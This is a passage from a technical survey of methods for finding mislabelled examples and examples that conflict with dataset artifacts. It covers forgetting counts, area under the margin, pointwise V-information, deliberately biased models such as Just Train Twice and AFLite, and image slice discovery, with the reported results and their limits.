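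The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Pandia and colleagues selected examples at the extremes of the map, while Qin and colleagues penalised them. Neither team measured whether its selection weakened correlations between features and labels, so Gardner and colleagues' finding about SNLI has not been tested on instruction data.

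## Forgetting events, margins and usable information

Data maps use the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Another score for individual examples counts how often a prediction goes from right to wrong during training. A second averages the gap between the label's score and the highest score among the other labels, and a third compares a model that reads the input with one that doesn't.

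### Forgetting events

A forgetting event occurs when a model classifies an example correctly at one check during training and incorrectly at the next. If successive predictions are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and right, the example has two forgetting events. An example that the model never classifies correctly has none, and neither does one that it learns and never forgets. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) therefore ranked the never-learned examples as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often. To save computation, they checked an example only when it came up in a training batch, so their counts are lower bounds.

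Many examples are never forgotten once learned. Across five runs, this was true of 91.7% of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 75.3% of a version with the pixels scrambled in a fixed order. The share was 31.3% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. Toneva and colleagues then removed the least-forgotten images from CIFAR-10 and retrained the network. They could discard 30% of the images with little effect on accuracy, and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 points, whereas removing images at random quickly made the network worse. For MNIST, they could discard 80%.

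Some of the most-forgotten images are correctly labeled but unusual, and others have wrong labels. When the researchers changed a random 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the relabeled images were among the most forgotten, and the network forgot every one of them at least once or never learned it.

At the other end of the ranking, one typical never-forgotten image shows a plane against a clear sky. The network may have learned the shape of a plane or just the colour of the sky, and its forgetting count for the image would be zero either way.

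Forgetting is more useful for finding bias-conflicting examples, on which an artifact points to the wrong label. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on datasets with known artifacts. It measured average precision, which is high when the bias-conflicting examples are near the top of the ranking. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of bias-conflicting examples in the data.

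| Dataset | Artifact | Forgetting count | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 23.9% | 4.7% |
| UrbanCars | object beside the car | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | indoor or outdoor scene | 35.9% | 30.4% |

Even on Waterbirds, where the signal is strongest, someone reading down the list would find mostly bias-aligned images. Two other scores from a trained model, the size of its error and the uncertainty of its prediction, were clearly better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison.

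### Fine-tuning on forgotten examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used forgetting to reduce reliance on artifacts without listing them beforehand. They called an example forgettable if a model forgot it at least once or never learned it. They trained a simple model, which ignores word order, on MNLI for five epochs and found 63,390 forgettable examples out of 392,703.

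The forgettable examples lack the usual artifacts. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain one of six words, including "no" and "never", compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. The correlation between word overlap and entailment also reverses slightly.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on all the data for three epochs, then on only the forgettable examples for three more. They did the same for FEVER and for QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled by whether they are paraphrases. For each task, they also used a test set designed to penalise reliance on a known artifact. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

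| Training data | Ordinary test: before | After | Artifact test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.1 | HANS | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.0 | PAWS | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| FEVER | 86.1 | 87.1 | FEVER-Symmetric | 57.7 | 61.0 |

Extra training alone does not explain the gain. When the second stage used 63,390 random MNLI examples, accuracy on HANS was 63.6%.

The forgettable examples helped only a model that had already learned the task. BERT reached 49.6% on MNLI when trained only on its own 17,748 forgettable examples, compared with 74.7% when trained on a random set of the same size. Small ambiguous subsets failed similarly in dataset cartography.

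The second stage also made no difference on several other tests, including the part of MNLI that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead took the forgettable examples from a model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on that part rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. The forgettable examples therefore seem to counter whichever artifacts the simpler model relied on. Choosing that model requires some idea of what the artifacts are, which weakens the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge.

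### Area under the margin

A forgetting count ignores how wrong a prediction was. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, used logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. The margin at epoch t is the logit z of the assigned label y minus the highest logit among the other labels, and the area under the margin (AUM) is its average over T epochs:

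M_t(x, y) = z_t,y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_t,i(x)

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ M_t(x, y)

Suppose that a photo of a bird has the label "dog":

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "dog" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Highest other logit | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Margin | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

By the fifth epoch the network has memorised the wrong label, but the AUM is still −1.1. Until then, training on correctly labelled birds pushed the prediction for this photo towards "bird", and only training on the photo itself pushed it towards "dog".

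No single cut-off works for every dataset. In a version of CIFAR-100 with many wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the cut-off with a fake class:

1. Take N/(c + 1) random examples from a dataset with N examples and c classes, and give them all the label of a new class that doesn't exist. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, this is about 4,090.
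2. Train the network, and stop before it memorises the hardest examples.
3. Find the 99th percentile of AUM within the fake class.
4. Flag any other example whose AUM is no higher than this.
5. Repeat with different examples in the fake class, so that the first ones can also be checked.

Nothing in the images indicates the fake class, so the network can learn it only by memorising. Random labels from the existing classes would be less reliable, since some would happen to correct a labelling mistake.

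On WebVision50, whose labels come from web searches, the method flagged 17.8% of the images. Removing them lowered the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On CIFAR-100 it removed 13% and lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, where people had checked the labels more carefully, it removed 2.7% and the error hardly changed.

The method works less well when the mistakes are systematic. In one test, 40% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class had the same wrong label. Cleaning lowered the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, compared with 10.8% for a network trained on only the correct labels. When wrong labels follow a pattern, training on some of them raises the margins of the others, so their margins are larger than those in the fake class. For the same reason, AUM would probably miss a labelling mistake that many annotators share.

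### Why a bias-conflicting example can look mislabelled

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 images of landbirds on land and very few of waterbirds on land, so a network soon associates land with the "landbird" label. For a correctly labelled waterbird on land, training on thousands of other images pushes the prediction towards "landbird", and the image's margin may be negative for much of the training run. The same applies to a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird". AUM measures how far the other examples push the prediction away from an image's label, so it may be low for both images.

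Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, measured the damage this can do on Colored MNIST, in which each digit usually has its own colour. Only 1% of the training images, about 540, were bias-conflicting, meaning their colour pointed to another digit. They also replaced 10% of the labels at random, which left almost 5,000 wrong. AUM and other cleaning methods removed nearly all the wrong labels but also removed bias-conflicting examples. On test images whose colour did not predict the digit, accuracy was 39.2% without cleaning and 23.9% after cleaning with AUM. Of six other methods for handling wrong labels, only one improved accuracy, to 41.9%.

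When Ahn and Yun gave the bias-conflicting examples 50 times their normal weight, the cleaning methods mostly kept them and still removed the wrong labels. This requires knowing which examples they are. The researchers' practical alternative was to train a biased model on the examples that looked easy and then measure the entropy of its predictions:

H(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several labels. It does not depend on the assigned label, so a familiar image with a wrong label can still have low entropy. An image whose shape and colour conflict should have high entropy. Sampling high-entropy images more often, and then using a training loss less sensitive to wrong labels, raised accuracy on Colored MNIST to 91.8%. On a version of CIFAR-10 with blur and other distortions as the artifact, accuracy rose only from 25.4% to 26.1%. The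 approach may work well only when the artifact is as simple as colour.

Wrong labels can also be found by checking which examples a network forgets when it is trained on new data. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of a dataset until it fitted every example, then continued training on the other half. They scored each example from the first half by the epoch of this second stage after which the network never again classified it correctly. The network tended to forget mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the score identified the wrong labels with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for scores from the first stage.

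This score separates mislabeled examples from some kinds of difficult examples, but apparently not from examples that conflict with an artifact. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, the images it forgot fastest also included horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. The researchers took this as evidence that the network relied on backgrounds. Using the score to delete mislabeled examples would also have deleted the images that could correct that reliance.

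*Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (2024) uses the whole sequence of training signals, on the grounds that a single number cannot separate wrong labels from correct ones. It adds deliberately mislabelled copies of examples, learns what their training histories look like, and sorts the original examples into two clusters, clean and mislabelled. Correctly labelled bias-conflicting examples could still end up in the mislabelled cluster if their histories resemble those of the mislabelled copies.

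A wrong label can also go undetected. If a waterbird on land is labelled "landbird", the label agrees with the background, so the network may learn it easily, and a low margin would not reveal the error. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds already contains mislabelled images, and introduces a test in which up to 60% of the minority groups' labels are wrong and the other groups' labels are clean. Most studies of wrong labels spread the errors evenly, which makes this case easy to overlook.

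### Pointwise V-information

The third score, V-usable information, measures how much the input helps a chosen family of models, called V, predict the label. For example, encrypting a film review does not remove any information about its sentiment, since anyone with the key could decrypt it, but BERT could no longer use that information.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended this idea to individual examples. They fine-tuned one model, g′, on the inputs and labels, and another, g, on the same labels with an empty string in place of each input. The second model can learn only how common the labels are. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an example is

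PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y | empty)

With three equally common labels, g gives each a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the correct label 0.9, the PVI is −0.15 + 1.58, or about 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it 0.05, the PVI is about −2.74 bits, so the model would have done better without the input. The average PVI over held-out examples is the dataset's V-information. PVI is to V-information as PMI is to mutual information.

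Very low PVI scores often indicate labeling mistakes. In one SNLI test pair, the premise describes a woman laughing, the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing", and the label is entailment. Its PVI was −7.9 bits, so BERT gave the assigned label a probability of roughly 0.1%.

In another of the ten lowest-scoring pairs, the women in the premise are "enjoying a game of table tennis" and those in the hypothesis "are playing ping pong". The pair is correctly labelled as entailment, but its PVI was −8.7. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that entailed pairs with no words in common had the lowest average PVI in SNLI, so the low score may well reflect a reliance on word overlap, a problem PVI shares with AUM.

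PVI becomes more informative about artifacts when researchers retrain the model on part of the input. These are the average scores for BERT on SNLI, in bits:

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

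The hypothesis alone provides nearly half of the usable information, which is strong evidence of artifacts. Word order seems to matter little in SNLI, but the result for shuffled words is harder to interpret because comparing the words of the two sentences is a legitimate part of the task.

### Dropping tokens

Training a new model for every word would take too long. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead kept g′ fixed, deleted a token t from each held-out example that contained it, and measured how much less probable the correct label became. For the examples of one class, the score is the average of

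log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g′(y | x without t)

If deleting a word lowers the label's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the word's score is 1.58 bits. For contradictions in SNLI, "Nobody" had the highest score, 7.3 bits, which means that deleting it divides the probability by about 150. "No", "sleeping" and "cat" were also in the top ten, as in the earlier PMI lists.

In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the top words for ungrammatical sentences were "book" (2.7 bits), "is" (2.7), "was" (2.3) and "of" (2.3), while no word scored above 0.3 for grammatical sentences. BERT seems to treat a sentence as grammatical unless something in it suggests otherwise. The researchers describe auxiliary verbs and prepositions as artifacts of the ungrammatical label.

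That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because deleting a word can change the correct label. Removing "is" from "She is sings" corrects the sentence, so a model that understood grammar should also change its prediction. Token deletion is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than edits that preserve the correct label.

The SNLI lists give another reason for caution. "Sleeping" scores 2.3 bits for contradiction and 2.4 for entailment. BERT probably needs the word to compare the sentences in many of these pairs, since a word that was only a clue to contradiction should not also help the model recognise entailment.

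For hate speech, the researchers tested 50 potentially offensive words together, which they picked by hand and many of which were slurs. Their dataset consists of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the full text provided 0.724 bits of usable information. When they deleted everything except the 50 words, the posts still provided 0.490 bits, about two thirds of the total. Nearly all of this, 0.482 bits, remained after they accounted for whether the post's sentiment was positive, negative or neutral.

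A slur is real evidence of hate speech, so the 0.490 bits cannot all come from artifacts. A model that mainly matches words could still miss hateful posts without slurs and flag harmless posts that contain them. Some of the top words for the "offensive" label were variants of a slur that speakers of African-American English use among themselves. If annotators routinely marked posts with these words as offensive regardless of context, the labels may be biased. Deciding which labels are wrong requires knowing how people use the words.

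### How the scores compare

All three scores are worst for examples whose labels are hard for the model to predict from the rest of the data, so their overlap is unsurprising. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.74 between an example's number of forgetting events and its average margin when forgotten. PVI closely follows confidence on a data map.

They differ in what they record:

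- A forgetting count treats a narrow mistake and a confident one alike.
- AUM keeps a trace of early mistakes even after the network has memorised the label.
- PVI ignores the course of training and has an upper limit, 1.58 bits with three equally common labels, so it barely distinguishes among very easy examples.

The scores are fairly stable between runs. The average correlation was 0.89 for forgetting counts on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.87 for PVI on SNLI. The correlation for PVI between different models was above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

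Recent work mostly uses such scores to choose or clean training data. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to shrink large datasets. *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Yang and Weng, 2025) ranks examples by how much each contributes to the mutual information between inputs and labels. On MNIST with corrupted labels, training on the high-scoring examples improved accuracy by up to 15% over random selection. If a dataset contains an artifact, selecting high-scoring examples could favour bias-aligned ones, since their labels are also the easiest to predict.

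Training on the hardest examples does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked examples by the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the label, and trained on the hardest 40%. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised worst-group accuracy from 58.2% to 74.6% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 77.4% to 63.0% on CivilComments. When they fixed the number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest ones within each group was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved some of the smallest selections, possibly because it removed mislabelled images.

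These scores, like confidence and variability, cannot separate an artifact from easy content without outside knowledge. The hypothesis-only test comes closest, but it relies on knowing that the task requires both sentences. For hate speech or film reviews, where a single word can be legitimate evidence, there is no equally simple rule for which part of the input should be uninformative.

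## Using a deliberately biased model to flag examples

A hypothesis-only classifier relies on artifacts because it receives only half of the input. Researchers can also bias a model by limiting how much it learns, which doesn't require knowing what to hide. If artifacts are easier to learn than the task, the examples that this biased model labels correctly and confidently are probably bias-aligned, and the examples it mislabels are probably bias-conflicting.

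Most of these methods date from 2020 and 2021 and were designed to train a second model (the main model) that relies less on artifacts. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) describes the approach as still common. Papers usually report the main model's accuracy, but someone who wants a detector needs to know how many flagged examples conflict with an artifact and how many such examples the biased model fails to flag.

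### When the artifact is easier than the task

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested the assumption on a version of Colored MNIST in which 99% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. A network trained to name the digit labelled 50.3% of test images correctly when colour no longer predicted the digit, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the misleading clue, accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% for a network trained without the correlation. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but colour is much easier to learn than shape.

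The order of learning also differed. When the task was to classify the digit, the loss on bias-aligned images soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell only later. The two losses were almost indistinguishable when the task was to classify the colour. A biased model can therefore detect only artifacts that are easier to learn than the task. The artifacts it misses also do less harm, at least to a network of the same kind.

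### Limiting the data or the size of the model

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, deliberately limited BERT by training it on little data. They first planted an artifact in MNLI by adding a number to 30% of the hypotheses. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored about 100% on test examples whose number matched the label and almost 0% on those whose number did not. For the unmodified MNLI, they trained the biased model on 2,000 examples for three epochs.

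They repeated the examples to make the model confident. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, it gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4. Confidence matters because one of their methods multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. At p = 0.95, the example keeps 5% of its weight in the main model's training, but at p = 0.4 it keeps 60%.

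The biased model can also be a small network. *Learning from others' mistakes* used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model. The researchers sorted 1,000 of TinyBERT's most confident errors on MNLI's training data by hand. In 43% of them, TinyBERT had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment when the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. Both artifacts were already known. The researchers also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often accompanied predictions of contradiction. Reading the errors can therefore suggest new features, though the most confident errors are also the most likely to show a clear pattern.

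A product of experts adds the biased model's logits to the main model's during training. When the biased model gives the correct label a high probability, the combined loss is low and the main model learns little from the example. The main model learns more from examples where the biased model gives a wrong label a high probability, because it has to outweigh that error to lower the loss.

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) instead trained a small and a large model together. They minimised the loss of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the loss of the small model alone. With the extra term, the total loss is lower if the small model handles a pattern that both could learn. They also constrained the two to be independent given the label, so that the models would not learn the same patterns.

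### A loss that favours easy examples

Nam and colleagues biased a full-sized network by changing its loss. If p is the probability of the correct label, their biased model minimises

(1 − p^q)/q

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. Its gradient is p^q times the gradient of cross-entropy, so it reduces the influence of examples that the network finds hard. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one at p = 0.1. Relative to cross-entropy, the easy example therefore pulls about 4.7 times as hard as the difficult one.

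The difficult example still has the larger pull overall. Under cross-entropy, the pull on the correct label's logit is 1 − p, which is nine times as large for the difficult example as for the easy one. Under the new loss, it is about twice as large. This change accumulates over training, because whatever the network learns first keeps a larger share of the influence than it would under cross-entropy.

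The main model trains at the same time, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_M)

Here CE_B and CE_M are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and main models. These invented cases show how it works:

| Example | Biased model's p | Main model's p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Bias-conflicting | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Wrong label | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

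The bias-conflicting example gets about 19 times the weight of the bias-aligned one. The mislabelled example gets about 12 times the weight of the bias-aligned one, even though neither model predicts its label well.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped the special loss and relied on early stopping. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, T.
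2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, which form the error set.
3. Train a new network on data in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.

Without early stopping, memorisation could leave the error set empty.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets with known artifacts. One was CelebA, a set of celebrity photos labeled blond or not blond, in which blond men are rare. For each dataset, they identified the group on which ordinary training gave the lowest accuracy, then measured the error set's precision and recall for that group. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that is in the error set.

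| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MNLI | neutral, with negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | lowest-scoring identity and label | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Recall is high except on MNLI, but precision is low on every dataset. The MNLI figures imply that the network misclassified about 30% of the training set, so its error set was too large to serve as a shortlist. Some of the misclassified examples may conflict with other artifacts, such as word overlap, which this measurement does not cover.

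### What else is in an error set

Waterbirds has a second bias-conflicting group, landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is in the error set, and combining those figures with the group sizes gives these approximate counts:

| Group | Training images | In the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
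| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

If both bias-conflicting groups count as correct finds, precision rises to about 46%, but recall falls to about 49%. More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background points to the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network gets these wrong because only 23% of the training images are waterbirds. The pattern is stronger in CelebA, where blond women make up about three quarters of the error set. The errors partly reflect how rare a label is, which counting labels would also show.

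These bias-aligned errors, the waterbirds on water, were still useful for training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7% with the full error set, but only to 80.7% without them. Accuracy was 86% when every image in the error set was replaced with a random one from the same group. The method therefore seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and the choice of images within each group seems to matter little.

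Accuracy gains are also poor evidence of detection because similar gains are possible without detecting any examples. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, close to the 69.9% from a method that uses group labels in training. But Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well as using group labels.

### Measurements from 2025

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, measured the recall of minority examples for four kinds of biased model: TinyBERT, an under-trained BERT, a heavily regularised BERT and BERT-large. Recall ranged from 92.7% to 97.1% across MNLI, FEVER, QQP and CivilComments. BERT-large found 93.9% of the minority examples in MNLI, although a large model should be the least suitable for this task.

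They don't report precision, so these figures don't show much about how well the method detects minority examples. A model that got every example wrong would have a recall of 100%. TinyBERT misclassified about a third of MNLI's development examples in *Learning from others' mistakes*, and if its error rate on the training data was similar, most of the flagged examples may not belong to any minority group. The recall on MNLI is much higher than Liu and colleagues' 67.1%, perhaps because the two teams counted different examples as the minority.

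A ranking of examples is more useful than a fixed error set because users can choose how far down to read. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) varied the cut-off on a version of Colored MNIST with 249 bias-conflicting images among 55,000. At the strictest setting, the method flagged about 28 images, all bias-conflicting. Precision was close to 100% at a setting six times as loose, which would flag about 165 images and find roughly two thirds of the bias-conflicting ones. At a setting 20 times as loose, precision was below 40%, but it could not have exceeded 45% because about 550 images were flagged and only 249 were bias-conflicting.

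These results are much better than those for Waterbirds, but colour is an unusually simple artifact and every label has the same kind of shortcut. They also show that choosing the cut-off requires a rough idea of how many bias-conflicting examples there are.

### Repeated filtering with linear classifiers

AFLite, the filter that Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced for WinoGrande, repeatedly discards the examples whose labels weak models (linear classifiers on embeddings) predict most reliably. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, turned it into a general method that can also stop once the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size. For SNLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, set those examples aside, and used the model to compute embeddings for the rest.

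An example's predictability score is the share of predictions about it that were correct. If it was held out 50 times and the classifiers got it right 45 times, its score is 0.9. Repeating the filtering matters because removing some examples weakens the correlation that made others predictable. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original SNLI, 62.6% after repeated filtering, and 72.1% when the researchers removed the same number of examples in a single pass with one model.

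The filter removed many of the artifacts in the hypotheses. RoBERTa's accuracy when given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. That is still well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels, so some artifacts remained.

Le Bras and colleagues also planted an artifact in synthetic data. The points lay in concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, but 75% of them had extra features that revealed the class. AFLite removed enough of these points to make the task hard again for a linear model, while a non-linear one could still solve it. It also removed most of the points whose labels had been flipped, presumably because the planted features matched the new labels. A wrong label that contradicts every easy pattern would have a low predictability score, so AFLite would keep it.

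Real datasets have no list of artifacts to check the removed examples against. Human accuracy on SNLI, measured by how well annotators agreed, fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. The remaining data may also contain a larger share of debatable labels. RoBERTa's 30-point fall therefore doesn't measure how much it had relied on artifacts, especially since the filter selected examples that were hard for RoBERTa's own embeddings. When the filter used embeddings from an older model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the filtered data.

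### When the biased model learns the task

A biased model that is too capable no longer detects artifacts. When Nam and colleagues trained their biased model with ordinary cross-entropy on Colored MNIST, it labeled nearly half of the bias-conflicting images correctly and so didn't flag them. The main model then reached 49.9% accuracy, no better than with ordinary training, compared with 74.0% when they trained the biased model with the special loss.

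*Learning from others' mistakes* reports a more severe failure. When the biased model had 41.4 million parameters instead of 4 million, the main model scored 97% on the HANS examples where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, but 3% on those where the rule is right and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. The biased model had learned enough of the task that the main model was mostly learning to predict something other than the biased model's answer.

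Clark and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained their small model on its own. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, and they concluded that the small model had learned "far more than just the bias". To fix this, they trained the two models jointly, but that failed when both models were the same size.

Even a model trained on 2,000 examples learns some of the task. Utama and colleagues trained ten such models and tested them on MNLI's development set, divided into easy pairs, which a simple classifier gets right, and hard pairs, which it gets wrong. When the classifier used word overlap, the models scored 79% to 85% on the easy pairs and 56% to 59% on the hard ones. When it used only the hypothesis, they scored 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. The gap suggests that the models relied on both artifacts. But their accuracy on the hard pairs was well above the 33% expected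 from guessing, so many bias-conflicting examples would not show up as errors.

### Too few errors, or the wrong ones

The stronger an artifact is, the fewer examples conflict with it. In one test, *Learning from others' mistakes* added a code for the label to 20,000 MNLI examples and varied how often the code was right. If the code were right 99% of the time, only 200 examples would contradict it. The main model's accuracy fell sharply when the code was nearly always right, because the biased model made hardly any errors for it to learn from.

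Training for too long has a similar effect. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they trained the first network for 40 to 60 epochs, but worse ones when they trained it for much less or much longer. Keeping the error set fixed also mattered. When they replaced it every 10 epochs with the main model's current errors, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they replaced it every 50 epochs. As the main model learns the bias-conflicting examples, they drop out of its errors and lose their extra weight.

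*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) avoids the memorisation problem by training the biased model on generated images that carry the same bias, then using it to classify the real training images. The biased model wasn't trained on the real images, so it can't have memorised the exceptions among them. But this only helps if the image generator reproduces the artifact.

Held-out data may not supply the missing errors. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a model's errors to identify the concepts the model relies on. It found that when the audit data had the same bias as the model, informative errors, such as false positives that contain the artifact, were rarer and the results were less certain.

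When some labels are wrong, the biased model's errors include mislabeled examples as well as bias-conflicting ones. In Ahn and Yun's noisy version of Colored MNIST, even if the error set contained every bias-conflicting image, every mislabeled image and nothing else, only about 10% of it would be bias-conflicting. Korakakis and colleagues changed 5% of the labels in MNLI and found that Just Train Twice then scored 36.9% on the ordinary test, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training. This comparison is hard to interpret because ordinary training scored 84.9% without the noise, and 5% wrong labels should not normally cause so large a drop.

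### Tuning with the labels the method should not need

These methods don't use group labels to train either model, but most of them use group labels to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues selected the number of epochs and the extra weight by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing the group of every validation example. When they selected by average accuracy instead, the results were much worse:

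| Worst-group accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |

All four figures on the right are below those of ordinary training tuned by worst-group accuracy, which were 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

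The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 images with group labels were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, although half as many gave 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 were enough. Labelling so few images takes little work, but someone must already suspect the artifact to define the groups, so the method is more useful for finding examples that conflict with a suspected artifact than for discovering an unknown one.

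Clark and colleagues also used examples from the out-of-distribution tests to choose their settings, though the same value of 0.2 worked in all their experiments. Utama and colleagues come closest to doing without such knowledge. They looked for a biased model that was 60% to 70% accurate on training examples it had not seen and had confidence above 0.9 in more than 90% of its predictions. Neither condition requires group labels. With the product of experts, the main model scored 68.5% on HANS, compared with 61.5% for ordinary BERT and 67.9% for a version designed with prior knowledge of word overlap. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%.

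Their rule comes from an experiment with one planted artifact, so the right accuracy range could differ for another task. Results can also vary between runs. One of their biased models learned nothing and guessed at random, which is easy to notice and fix by drawing another sample. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) used a biased model trained for one epoch to infer the groups in CelebA and reported better results than ordinary training, but only for the three best seeds. Someone without group labels would have no obvious way to identify those seeds.

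## Finding spurious attributes in image datasets

A biased model can pick out images that conflict with an artifact, but someone still has to work out what those images have in common. In text, words can be counted as candidate features. Images have no equivalent vocabulary because a single pixel means very little, so someone has to find and name an attribute such as "on land" before computing its PMI or odds ratio.

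*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes classifiers that were trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. As a result, they often make mistakes on patients without a drain. If the dataset recorded which X-rays contain a drain, researchers could use the same statistics as for words. CelebA records 40 attributes for each face, but many image datasets record little more than the label.

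### Grouping errors into slices

A slice is a subset of the data that shares some property. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model makes unusually many errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, also called Domino, has three steps:

1. Turn each image into an embedding with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP gives an image and a phrase similar embeddings if the phrase describes the image.
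2. Sort the images into slices with a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups.
3. Find the phrase that best describes each slice.

The mixture model uses each image's embedding z, its label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. It looks for the slices that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

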